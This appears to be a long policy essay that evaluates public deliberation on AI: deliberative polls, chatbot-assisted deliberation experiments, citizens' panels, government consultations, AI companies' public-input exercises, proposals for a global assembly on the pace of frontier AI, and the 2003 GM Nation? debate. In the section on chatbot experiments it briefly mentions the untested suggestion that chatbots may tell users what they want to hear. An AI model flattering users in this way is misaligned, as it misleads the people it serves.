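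The Industry-Wide Forum asked questions that the AI industry was already considering, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Participants could say how an agent should behave when it handles their money, but could not easily say that companies should release agents more slowly, or not at all, because none of the proposals included this. The chatbot forum that Meta sponsored in 2023 had the same limit. It asked whether chatbots should be human-like and which sources they should cite. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also commissioned deliberative projects, according to The Living Library's *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*.

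The lab does take precautions. Before the Industry-Wide Forum, academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of them sat on the expert panels. These precautions guard against a slanted account of a proposal, but much less against the omission of a proposal, since reviewers tend to check what is in a document. Organisers could do more by inviting the sponsor's strongest critics to add their own proposals, or by letting participants call an expert who is not on the list.

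Even organisers with no stake in the result have to make choices that participants cannot see. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) speaks highly of Deliberative Polls but concedes that experts cannot select the briefing material from a "view from nowhere". Catastrophic AI risk makes the selection unusually hard, because experts' estimates of its probability run from almost zero to 99 percent, and the median researcher's is near the bottom. An organiser could give the two extremes equal time or divide the time in proportion to opinion in the profession. Equal time would overstate how common extreme alarm is among researchers, while proportional time could leave participants with only a few minutes of the argument they most need to assess. Neither rule is neutral, but an organiser can at least publish the one she used and tell participants how common each expert's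 view is.

Every other way of consulting the public has this problem too, so it is a weaker argument against deliberation than it looks. Pollsters and campaigners also choose their questions. A Deliberative Poll at least publishes its briefing, so outsiders can object to it.

### Changes of opinion as evidence

Groups can change their minds for bad reasons, so a change in opinion doesn't prove that people thought hard, though organisers often present it that way. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, reports an experiment in which residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions in groups drawn from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. They had deliberated in the everyday sense, but had mostly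 heard their own opinions repeated. Deliberative Polls guard against this with mixed groups, moderators and a briefing that covers both sides.

Good deliberation can also leave the balance of opinion almost unchanged. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who had taken a side, 57.0 percent favoured finishing them at the start and 59.2 percent after a three-day session, according to figures in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). The poll would count as a failure if success meant a shift in the balance of opinion, even though more than a third of the panel was undecided at the start and almost nobody was at the end.

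Participants in deliberative exercises on AI have tended to become more positive about it. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues held a Deliberative Poll, with a control group, on using AI to place refugees, assign people to welfare-to-work programmes and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Perceptions of AI also became more positive in the 2023 chatbot forum, which had 1,545 participants in four countries, and in the Liverpool assembly. Informed people may like AI better, at least for the everyday uses these exercises covered. But the same result would appear if organisers who work with AI found its benefits easier to explain than its dangers, and the Liverpool evaluation suggests that this happened there.

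An evaluator needs evidence beyond the direction of change to separate the two explanations. Arnesen and colleagues linked the rise in support to knowledge of the specific uses, which is better evidence than the rise alone. Argument repertoire, the number of reasons a person can give for and against a view, would also help. If the Liverpool participants had left with more reasons both to worry about AI and to welcome it, their optimism would look considered.

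### Similar changes from chatbots

Hewitt and colleagues have since run a harder test, using chatbots. They took 65 proposals from four of Stanford's American Deliberative Polls. Of these proposals, 34 were about chatbots and the rest were about elections, climate, taxes and benefits. They asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions on some of the proposals before and after a conversation with one of six AI models. They assigned three-quarters of the participants to discuss the proposals and the rest, a control group, to chat about travel.

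Conversations about the proposals averaged ten minutes. Across the 65 proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the Deliberative Polls. Opinions in the travel group did not follow the polls, so answering the survey twice and talking to a machine cannot explain the match. All six models had similar effects.

Hewitt and colleagues treat the polls as the standard and conclude that the chatbots' influence looks broadly desirable. But a reader who doubts the polls can take the same result as evidence against them. If ten minutes with a chatbot moves people the same way as hours of organised discussion, the direction of the change doesn't show that deliberation does anything special. Most of the change may come from the information that both provide. The two could even share a bias, since experts write the briefings and the models learned from a lot of expert writing.

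In the polls' favour, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on their 0 to 10 scale, but it did not narrow after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, although they did not test this. If they are right, human deliberation adds contact with opponents, who are less polite than a chatbot and harder to walk away from.

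Another experiment shows that the amount of opinion change reveals little about how well people deliberated. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants used an AI to reflect on a policy question before discussing it in a group. By the time the discussion started, 30 percent of them had changed their answer on a seven-point scale, compared with 17 percent of the control group. After the discussion, the total change was virtually the same in both groups (0.73 and 0.79 points), so the AI had brought some of the change forward without adding to it. The paper also warns that the early change could reflect either careful thought or steering by the AI.

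Chatbots are already part of some Deliberative Polls. Stanford (2026) reports that in Meta's forum on AI glasses, 56.5 percent of the American participants used a chatbot that answered questions only from the briefing materials. This restriction prevented the chatbot from adding slant from the wider internet, but also from supplying arguments missing from the briefing.

AI has so far been a poor substitute for human participants. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* describes an attempt to re-run the Shin-Kori poll with AI agents built from real survey respondents' records. The agents did not match the real panel's starting opinions or the way those opinions changed. After three rounds of debate, most agents in every simulated panel favored abandoning the reactors, which the real panel wanted to finish.

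### How much of this concerned catastrophe

None of the AI exercises described here asked participants about catastrophic risk. The October 2025 poll excluded generative AI, and with it the systems that most warnings are about. The Industry-Wide Forum covered shopping, money and medical tasks, and Arnesen and colleagues' poll covered decisions by public agencies. The Liverpool charter covers how local bodies should use data and AI. When the Liverpool evaluators asked people what they remembered from the first two days, the answers included the health service, energy use and data storage, and one was about how to control AI.

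These exercises therefore show that randomly chosen people will give up their time for a technical subject, and that most of them enjoy it. They don't show how such people handle an argument over human extinction. The Shin-Kori panel is a closer parallel, because a reactor accident is a rare disaster whose risk experts disagree about, but the panel could draw on decades of operating records from other reactors.

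Catastrophe came up once in the Liverpool evaluation. One participant wrote that they had "demonised" AI beforehand as a "bad master that will take over the world soon", and that they left with more confidence and trust in it. Organisers who wanted trust would count that as a success. The participant may have been right to stop worrying, but the programme did not cover whether AI could take over, and hearing how a hospital uses AI does not answer that question.

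## Success as changed decisions and institutions

People who judge public engagement by its influence on institutions count a deliberation as a failure if it changes nothing outside the room, even if the discussion itself went well. The classic statement of this view is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), by Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser at the US housing department. She called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", because officials can claim to have considered all sides while only some of those sides benefit.

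Her argument is stronger for catastrophic AI risk than for most subjects. A museum visitor who learns about gene editing benefits even if government policy stays the same. But understanding the danger of advanced AI, or calling for action through an assembly, protects nobody unless companies test their models more thoroughly or delay them, or governments make them do so.

Critics add that ignoring the results of an exercise can do harm, because the sponsor can present the event as a sign of public consent and people who feel used may not take part again. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which an average of only 32 percent of people across member countries thought their government was likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

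### Four levels of effect

An assembly can have influence even when its sponsor rejects some of its recommendations. For example, it might recommend that companies publish their most powerful models in full so that outsiders can inspect them, and a government might refuse because anyone could then strip out the safeguards. If the government gave that reason publicly, participants could at least check its reasoning. An evaluator therefore needs to record more than whether the sponsor followed the recommendations.

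| Level of effect | What the sponsor does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Takes delivery of the results | A named official or executive attended the presentation or acknowledged the report |
| Reply | Says publicly what it accepts, what it rejects and why | A published answer to each recommendation |
| Changed decision | Does something it would not otherwise have done | A draft and a final version that differ in a way participants asked for, with no better explanation |
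| Changed way of deciding | Makes public input a regular part of its decisions | A rule, budget or permanent body that obliges it to ask again |

A sponsor can skip levels, for example by changing a decision without replying, or by setting up a permanent forum and ignoring everything it produces.

Aaronson and Moreno use an older scale, the spectrum of public participation published by the professional association IAP2. Its five levels are inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Each describes the role a sponsor promises the public, and at the highest level the sponsor promises to implement whatever the public decides. The levels in the table describe what the sponsor then did. An evaluator needs to know both the promise and the action, because a ministry that rejects advice for stated reasons has kept its word if it promised only to listen and reply, but not if it promised to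 implement the advice.

### Why influence is hard to prove

To trace influence, an evaluator starts with the sponsor's position before the exercise, as shown in drafts, budgets and speeches. She then looks for later changes that match a specific recommendation, asks officials who read it and what they had been planning, and searches for other causes. The last step is usually the hardest, because lobbyists, journalists and other governments press for many of the same things as an assembly, and officials have a reason to tell an interviewer that they listened.

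Sponsors also pick the recommendations they like. In *Cherry-picking Participation* (2018), Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues followed 571 proposals from local participatory processes in Spain. Authorities were more likely to accept proposals that were cheap, did not challenge existing policy and already had supporters inside the municipality. Counting only accepted proposals will therefore favor exercises that asked for the least, so evaluators should also record how much the sponsor had to change its plans.

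An experiment can sometimes settle whether public input caused a decision. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a budget proposal and gave randomly chosen state legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. An organiser could likewise send an assembly's report on AI to a random half of a parliament's members first and compare what the two halves do. The method doesn't work when one person, such as a company's chief executive, makes the decision, because there is no comparison group.

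### Consensus conferences in Denmark

Denmark has the best-known record of advice from ordinary citizens reaching a parliament. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, ran consensus conferences. In each one, about 15 citizens studied a disputed technology, questioned experts in public and wrote a joint report. After the first conference, on gene technology, parliament declined to fund work on genetically modified animals in its first biotechnology research programme. This fits the definition of a changed decision reasonably well, although some politicians already had doubts.

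Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, studied the people the conferences were supposed to influence. He surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and used a representative opinion poll to find out whether the public had heard of the conferences. Politicians' accounts probably make both themselves and the conferences look better than they were, but they can reveal uses that never appear in a law, such as a question to a minister.

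Joss concluded that lay participation helps elected institutions assess technology but should not replace their own assessment. He also thought it was more likely to work where it connects with a strong and articulate civil society. A lay report needs people outside parliament, such as unions, charities and journalists, to keep asking what happened to it.

The same method has different effects in different countries. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared consensus conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. In Denmark, where the political system already included outside groups, the conference became part of ordinary policymaking. French officials used theirs to manage an issue that had escaped their control, and American activists organised one to promote their cause. A conference on AI in Washington that copied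 the Danish format would therefore probably work more like a campaign than a part of ordinary policymaking, however good the discussion was.

Even a new way of making decisions can be temporary. In 2011 the Danish government decided to stop funding the Board of Technology, which continued as a private foundation.

### The People's Panel on AI

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and AI companies discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems. In the same week Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, convened a People's Panel on AI with 11 members from across England. Over four days they tried out generative AI tools, questioned experts, deliberated with professional facilitators and went to sessions of the AI Fringe, a series of public events around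 the summit.

*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Tim Davies, 2023) lists the panel's seven recommendations, beginning with a global governing body for AI that would include citizens. Others include training for workers whose jobs change, and a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open after an accident. The panel's members welcomed the summit's attention to safety, but wanted to hear more about AI's present harms, the power of technologists and practical protection against AI as a weapon of mass destruction.

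This last request contradicts the industry chapter of the same report, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe 2023*, which states that existential risks matter but "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence", so the government should give priority to people's present-day concerns. The argument is circular if the public lacks influence only because nobody has offered it any. After following the summit for a few days, the members were interested in both existential risks and present-day concerns.

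The panel had little effect on institutions beyond getting its recommendations heard. People from Google, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the trade association techUK responded to the recommendations on the final day. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy head, called it the most important event of the week for him to attend. However, none of them could make policy for the governments at Bletchley. Two weeks later, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, Davies reported that two members would speak at a techUK conference and that an environmental charity had mentioned the panel in an account of its own event. He asked readers to tell him of any other uses.

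Two weeks is too soon to expect a change of policy, but an evaluator could later wrongly credit the panel with progress on its first recommendation, a global body. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which might look like a step towards that body. But the UN's process was already under way when the panel made its recommendation. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in October 2023, and that all 193 member states committed to more cooperation on AI in 2024.

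The organisers have a better claim to have shown that people with no background in AI could contribute to the debate, as they had set out to do. By Friday, members who had known little on Monday were presenting detailed proposals. This is the organisers' assessment, and they also edited the panel's chapter in the Fringe report. The demonstration has had some use since, because Davies cited the panel as a precedent when he asked the UN to let citizens question experts at its meetings.

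A later project involving the same organisation appears to have changed a decision. In 2025 the UK Department for Education commissioned a dialogue on generative AI in schools, in which teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions with more than 1,000 pupils over six weeks. Many pupils stressed that AI should not damage their relationships with teachers. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, says the dialogue led to changes in the government's standards for generative AI in schools. He has a stake in the claim, but it is plausible because the department had asked the question and controlled the standards. The People's Panel, by contrast, had no sponsor with a decision to make. It also helped that changing a school standard is much easier for a government than restraining the companies that build frontier AI.

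### Public comment in three countries

Governments more often invite written comments, which cost them little and come from people who have time to write. Aaronson and Moreno compared three such consultations on AI. They listed who responded, checked how each government publicised the call and looked for evidence that officials used the answers.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
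| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models whose inner workings anyone can download | A national plan for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Share from individuals or academics | 36% of published responses from individuals | 74% from individuals | 58% from academics |
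| What the government published | An interim response linking concerns to planned measures | A report that mentioned the comments without showing their effect | A final plan with the same structure as the draft |

Colombia's consultation is the clearest case of a formality. The ministry announced it on social media five days before it closed, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. The final plan came out six days after the deadline. When Aaronson and Moreno asked what had happened to the comments, the ministry replied that its technical team had analysed them carefully and included relevant contributions. That may be true, but the plan doesn't identify any change as a response to a comment.

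The American case shows why an outcome that people wanted is poor evidence that they influenced the decision. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for public comments on AI models that anyone can download. Many came from anonymous individuals, who strongly favoured keeping such models available. In July 2024 the agency recommended no immediate restrictions, which is roughly what these people had asked for. But companies that release open models wanted the same thing, and the agency did not explain in its report how far any of the comments had affected its conclusion.

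Aaronson and Moreno find that all three governments informed the public, consulted it and acknowledged the comments, but that none was "responsive". This seems too harsh on Australia. Its government held a town hall with 345 participants and several smaller meetings, replied in public to points from named submissions, and set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards after many people had called for specialist oversight. Judged by the four levels, that is a proper reply and possibly a changed decision. But the expert group's term ended in September 2024, and in December 2025 the government dropped its plan for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI and chose to rely mainly on existing laws.

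Who took part is a more serious problem than how few did, which the study emphasizes. Well under 0.1 percent of the population took part in each country, but a citizens' assembly involves far fewer people. Comment periods attract people who already follow the subject or have a stake in it, and lobbyists can answer 52 sub-questions more easily than a nurse can after a shift.

### What the companies changed

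AI companies could respond to the public faster than governments, because they don't need to pass a law. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what AI companies should do to make the technology safe. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to hear the results. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how participants repeatedly chose between two statements about what they wanted to make sure of, and could add statements of their own. They voted on 136 statements, of which participants had written 44, including all of the top five.

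Participants wanted regulation instead of a "Wild West", and cared more about good governance than about any single technical danger. They also worried that people would rely too heavily on systems they didn't understand. Six of them then discussed the results with OpenAI. In its written response, OpenAI said it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, joined the discussion and considered the findings. Citizens Foundation, which supplied the voting platform and has an incentive to publicize a success, doesn't name any change that resulted.

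One recommendation was that companies should test their models for overreliance. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, but a lawsuit explains this much better than the poll does. Two months earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide had sued the company, whereas the poll was mainly about misplaced trust in AI's answers.

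OpenAI has gone further with its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In 2023 it funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to try out ways of collecting public input, and early in 2024 it announced a permanent team to continue the work. In *Collective alignment* (2025), the company reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to contentious questions and comparing their preferences with the Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages, postponed other changes and refused the rest. Outsiders can compare the versions, so the changed decisions are documented. However, OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on, and the questions were about what a chatbot should say, not whether to train or release a more powerful one.

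Anthropic's record is similar. In Collective Constitutional AI, its 2023 exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic turned rules that Americans had proposed and voted for into written principles and trained a model on them. These principles overlapped by about half with the ones Anthropic had written. The publicly guided model was less biased than a comparison model on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. But it was a research model, and the exercise had much less effect on Anthropic's products. In the March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

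That changed a product, but it didn't become a regular practice. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts, and that Anthropic did not consult the public on the text. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme, also says that programme fell far short of what the company's reach could have supported.

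DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* similarly calls the companies' experiments promising but constrained. According to Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance*, companies and officials could easily keep early public-input projects separate from their main decisions. Stanford's forum on AI agents is consistent with this, since no company has reported a change as a result.

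Companies could make a stronger commitment by saying in advance which decisions the public may affect and by how much. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a framework for grading how democratic an AI organisation's decisions are, and outsiders could apply it to each kind of decision separately. A company might score well on decisions about how its chatbot talks to users but zero on decisions about the safety thresholds at which it would stop training, and only the second score matters much for catastrophic risk.

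### Events that promise no influence

Most public events about science would count as failures if judged by their influence on decisions. Lehr, McCallie and colleagues (2007) object to this result in *The Value of "Dialogue Events" as Sites of Learning*. They study evening events at museums and science centres, where scientists, policymakers and members of the public discuss subjects such as genetics. Most of these events have no formal link to any decision, so they would fail by Rowe and Frewer's criteria, which include influence, as did GM Nation?, which Lehr and colleagues cite as the standard example.

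One proposal is to separate exercises meant to give the public a part in decisions from events meant to build a wider culture of engagement, and to judge the latter as places of learning. Its proponents know this sounds like a return to the deficit model, and reply that rejecting that model doesn't require giving up on learning. One of their frameworks covers whether people build on each other's points, whether the experts dominate the conversation, and whether anyone leaves with new understanding or more interest.

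Like the similar defence of science cafés, this reply works where nobody has been promised a say. That includes the Harvard event with Nate Soares, which it would be unreasonable to mark down because Congress took no notice. But organisers can also use the distinction as an excuse. A ministry that holds a consultation, ignores it and then praises how much everyone learned has reclassified the exercise after seeing the result. Organisers can prevent this by stating before anyone signs up whether participants will influence a decision and, if so, which one.

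Lehr and colleagues also leave open how learning ultimately counts. People may later act on what they learned, as voters or employees, so an event with no link to policy could contribute to influence years afterwards that no evaluator will trace. That is a reason not to call the event worthless, but an organiser who wants credit for influence still has to show evidence of it.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

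In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies said that development might be moving too fast. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on companies to "pace the frontier", which means slowing down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without adding much detail. Eleven days after Amodei's call, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) proposed in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity should help bring about the slowdown. In 2023 they and Andrew Sorota had argued for choosing citizens at random to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*.

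Companies say they can't slow down alone, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would hand the lead to the other. Landemore and Tang think this is a stag hunt, though many people describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the others.

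Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. They give the value to one company of each combination of choices.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*. Slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is therefore better when *p* is above two-thirds. Anything that makes the rival's restraint easier to believe raises *p*, so it could end the race without a world authority to enforce a slowdown.

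Landemore and Tang say this assurance needs verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would help with verification. But rivals, especially rival governments, have little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies bring in and who judge them by the companies' own thresholds. An assembly independent of both companies and governments is supposed to be the credible witness.

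The argument's weakest point is the value it gives to racing alone. If that value were 5 in the table instead of 3, racing would be worth more than slowing down whatever the rival did, and no witness would help. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more because a temporary lead might end in ruin for everyone, including the leader. A government that considers catastrophe very unlikely would disagree and see a prisoner's dilemma. Before an assembly could reassure Washington and Beijing about each other, somebody would have to persuade both that the danger is real.

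A representative assembly would also draw about one member in six from China. American officials might doubt that those members could speak freely, and Chinese officials might distrust an assembly designed by Western academics. People chosen by lottery cannot inspect a data centre, so they would depend on the evaluators for the facts. They could more credibly judge whether the safety thresholds were acceptable and whether the evaluators had enough freedom. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests similar tasks, including setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

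Without a legal mandate, the assembly would have to rely on commitments and reputation. In an essay published a month earlier, Landemore outlined a global consultation in three stages. First, AI platforms would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from the technology and produce a draft constitution for AI within months. Smaller groups would then deliberate online. Finally, national assemblies would lead to a global one that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. She compared the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce directly but which governments and campaigners invoke. Those who refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to arrangements for sharing chips.

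Landemore concedes that many signatories violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights every day. The comparison also suggests that progress could be slow, since the UN General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948 and the two main treaties that turned its principles into binding law came into force only in 1976. Because governments adopted the declaration, it doesn't show what citizens can do without official power. Governments or companies would also have to impose the penalties Landemore suggests.

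Another problem is that her first stage depends on the companies it is meant to guide. She admits that AI models tend to flatten the world's moral differences, and that outsiders could find it hard to see how a model had turned millions of answers into one text. The later stages are supposed to correct this, but they are slower. If there is as little time as she fears, the draft the companies' models wrote might be the only one anybody uses.

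An assembly could still achieve something modest quite soon. Companies that have already promised to give evaluators access could also promise to publish a reply to the assembly's recommendations by a fixed date, with reasons for each refusal. If a company missed the date, journalists and legislators would at least have a specific failure to ask about. Getting a company to change a decision to train a model would be much harder, because the company might lose billions of dollars and its lead by complying, and nobody outside it could force it to.

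### The Citizens' Track at the UN

The Citizens' Track on AI aims for a place in an existing institution. A coalition that included Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly launched it at a roundtable in Geneva on 7 July 2026, the second day of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Connected by Data, 2026). The two-day Dialogue had more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

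Its supporters want communities around the world to hold their own assemblies on AI and connect them to official meetings. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* calls these connections "docking points", places in the process where officials have to hear and consider the results. In his submission to the UN before the Dialogue, Davies asked for public input to the agenda, speaking slots for people from earlier citizens' exercises and live links through which assemblies could question experts. He also asked for a record of how public input had shaped the discussions, with accessible feedback to contributors. Agreeing to the record would commit the UN to a reply, while the other requests would at most ensure that it received the public's input.

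Four discussion groups found the same gap at a meeting of 180 practitioners and officials in Geneva the day after the Dialogue. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports their finding that international AI governance had created places to talk but had not shown how outsiders' contributions affect outcomes. The meeting included a session on the Track, whose organisers hope to support hundreds of community assemblies.

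Even a docking point that worked perfectly would give the public only indirect influence over decisions. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's purpose, which is to discuss cooperation and share best practices. The Dialogue cannot order a company to stop training a model or a government to regulate one. A community assembly would first have to influence the Dialogue, which would then have to influence governments, and each step would weaken the message. The Track's supporters could reply that a global assembly has no better route, and that hundreds of local ones would also press their own governments directly. That direct pressure, which recalls Joss's point about civil society, is probably the Track's best prospect of changing a decision.

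Its goals also go well beyond preventing catastrophe. The submission prioritises literacy, human rights, capacity in poorer countries and people's everyday experience of AI, so communities might never discuss loss of control. Davies would think they had a right not to. An organiser concerned with extinction would have to persuade the assemblies to put the subject on their agendas.

According to its website, the Citizens' Track on AI had an interim secretariat at Connected by Data by September 2026 and was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. An evaluator could then check whether its agenda includes any question from a community assembly, and whether its published summary records what the delegates did with the answer.

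## The GM Nation? debate of 2003, judged by three sets of criteria

Most public engagement exercises on AI are too recent for anyone to know what effects they will have. GM Nation?, the British government's national debate on genetically modified crops, took place in 2003, and its evaluators judged it by three sets of criteria. Few other exercises give such a good chance to see whether different ideas of success lead to the same verdict.

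### How the debate worked

In 1998 the government began trials on working farms to find out how GM crops that tolerate weedkiller affect wildlife. Campaigners tried to destroy some of the fields. In 2001 the government's advisory commission on farm biotechnology, whose members disagreed about GM, proposed a public debate before ministers decided whether farmers could grow the crops commercially. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, agreed, and commissioned a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits to run alongside the debate. According to *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006), the government pledged to take the public's views into account as well as those of its expert advisers.

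An independent Steering Board with members from across the range of opinion oversaw the debate. Its chair, Malcolm Grant, wanted it to differ from ordinary consultation, which he described in the Open University's *The GM Nation review* as an "instruction and half-listen exercise". In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops, eight of them with people not involved in the subject, and used the participants' concerns to decide what the debate should cover.

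The public part lasted from 3 June to 18 July 2003. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, describe its three main elements:

- Six national meetings drew about 1,000 people in total. Local authorities and other large organisations hosted about 40 regional meetings, and voluntary groups held more than 600 local ones. Anyone could attend.
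- A website had about 24,000 visitors. People could fill in a form there, or on paper, with 13 questions about GM crops, and the organisers received 36,553 forms.
- Ten small groups, with 77 members in all, met twice. The organisers recruited the members to reflect the population, and excluded people already involved in the controversy. In the two weeks between meetings, members researched the subject on their own and kept diaries.

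The national meetings were much looser than a citizens' assembly. People picked up a booklet of arguments for and against GM but went straight into small groups with no time to read it, and there were no experts to question. Each group chose a member as moderator and talked for about an hour, and then a spokesperson had five or ten minutes to report to the whole room.

### Three sets of criteria, one of them late

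A team of social scientists led by Tom Horlick-Jones and including Gene Rowe evaluated the debate. The debate's budget did not cover an evaluation, so the team offered to do one without payment. The team estimated that the work cost about £175,000, or 15 to 20 percent of what the debate cost to run.

The team first needed to know the sponsor's aims, but the Steering Board had not written down its objectives and might not have done so without prompting. The Board eventually produced nine objectives and four indicators of success. It wanted the public to frame the issues, people "at the grass roots" to take part and the whole country to hear about the debate. One indicator was whether the debate's report affected government.

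Rowe and colleagues found most of the debate's objectives unclear, impossible to measure or trivial. For example, one was to be innovative and another was to give the government a report. The indicators didn't match the objectives either, so the team could judge only a few of the objectives.

The second set was the nine criteria that Rowe had published with Lynn Frewer. The evaluators left out cost-effectiveness, which participants could hardly judge, and changed "structured decision-making" to "structured dialogue" because nobody at the meetings had a decision to make. Rowe was in effect testing his own framework, and the team openly gave his membership as one reason for choosing it.

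The third set of criteria came from participants. Before asking any questions based on the published criteria, the evaluators asked people who had attended the national meetings what had been good and bad about them, and inferred from the answers what participants valued.

The Board's list reached the evaluators only after the first workshop, on 14 November 2002. Rowe and colleagues compare judging by criteria chosen afterwards to a football match in which nobody sees the goalposts until the final whistle. Anyone who dislikes the result can claim that the aim was different, and a sponsor can choose criteria that the result already meets.

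Some researchers argue that criteria fixed in advance can make an evaluator miss what matters in a new kind of event. Rowe and colleagues call a study without prior criteria an "assessment" rather than an evaluation. By that definition, their own work with the third set of criteria was an assessment, but it was still worth doing. Evaluators can use criteria fixed beforehand to check whether organisers kept their promises, and can learn from participants' answers what those promises left out.

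### Working around the organisers

The late start also caused practical problems. The debate's contractors were uneasy to learn partway through that outsiders would be scrutinising them. They let observers into only two of the ten small groups and kept them out of the workshop for people already active on GM, so the team had to rely on tape recordings of that workshop. The organisers also didn't want to give people a long questionnaire at the end of the meetings, because these already lasted several hours.

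Nobody had a full list of the local meetings. At one stage the most current list was on the website of a GM pressure group. The evaluators saw few of these meetings, but argue that this did little harm to their study, because the organisers didn't know about many of them either and so could not have used them in their report. This defence is fair, but it is also a serious criticism of the debate, because many people gave up an evening to take part and their views never reached the organisers.

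The team also decided not to tell the organisers about flaws it noticed during the debate. Rowe and colleagues accept that this may have made the debate worse, but they thought advising the Board would have ended their independence. The evaluators of the Liverpool residents' assembly on AI made the opposite choice, but silence makes more sense when the main purpose is to learn whether a new method works.

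### What participants thought of the national meetings

The evaluators gave people a short questionnaire at the end of each national meeting and a longer one to post back. *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2008) reports 620 replies to the first and 420 to the second. The table gives the short questionnaire's results, with the statements abbreviated. The remaining respondents neither agreed nor disagreed.

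| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Group of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The way the event was run allowed me to have my say | 78% | 15% | Process |
| It was clear what I was supposed to be doing | 71% | 20% | Process |
| There was enough time for everyone who wanted to speak | 49% | 45% | Process |
| The event gave me all the information I wanted | 34% | 51% | Process |
| Those taking part were a fair cross-section of the public | 34% | 57% | Process |
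| The organisers were not promoting a specific view | 61% | 18% | Acceptance |
| There was no hidden agenda | 23% | 56% | Acceptance |
| The government will take the feedback seriously | 16% | 72% | Acceptance |
| The event came too late to influence policy | 80% | 11% | Acceptance |

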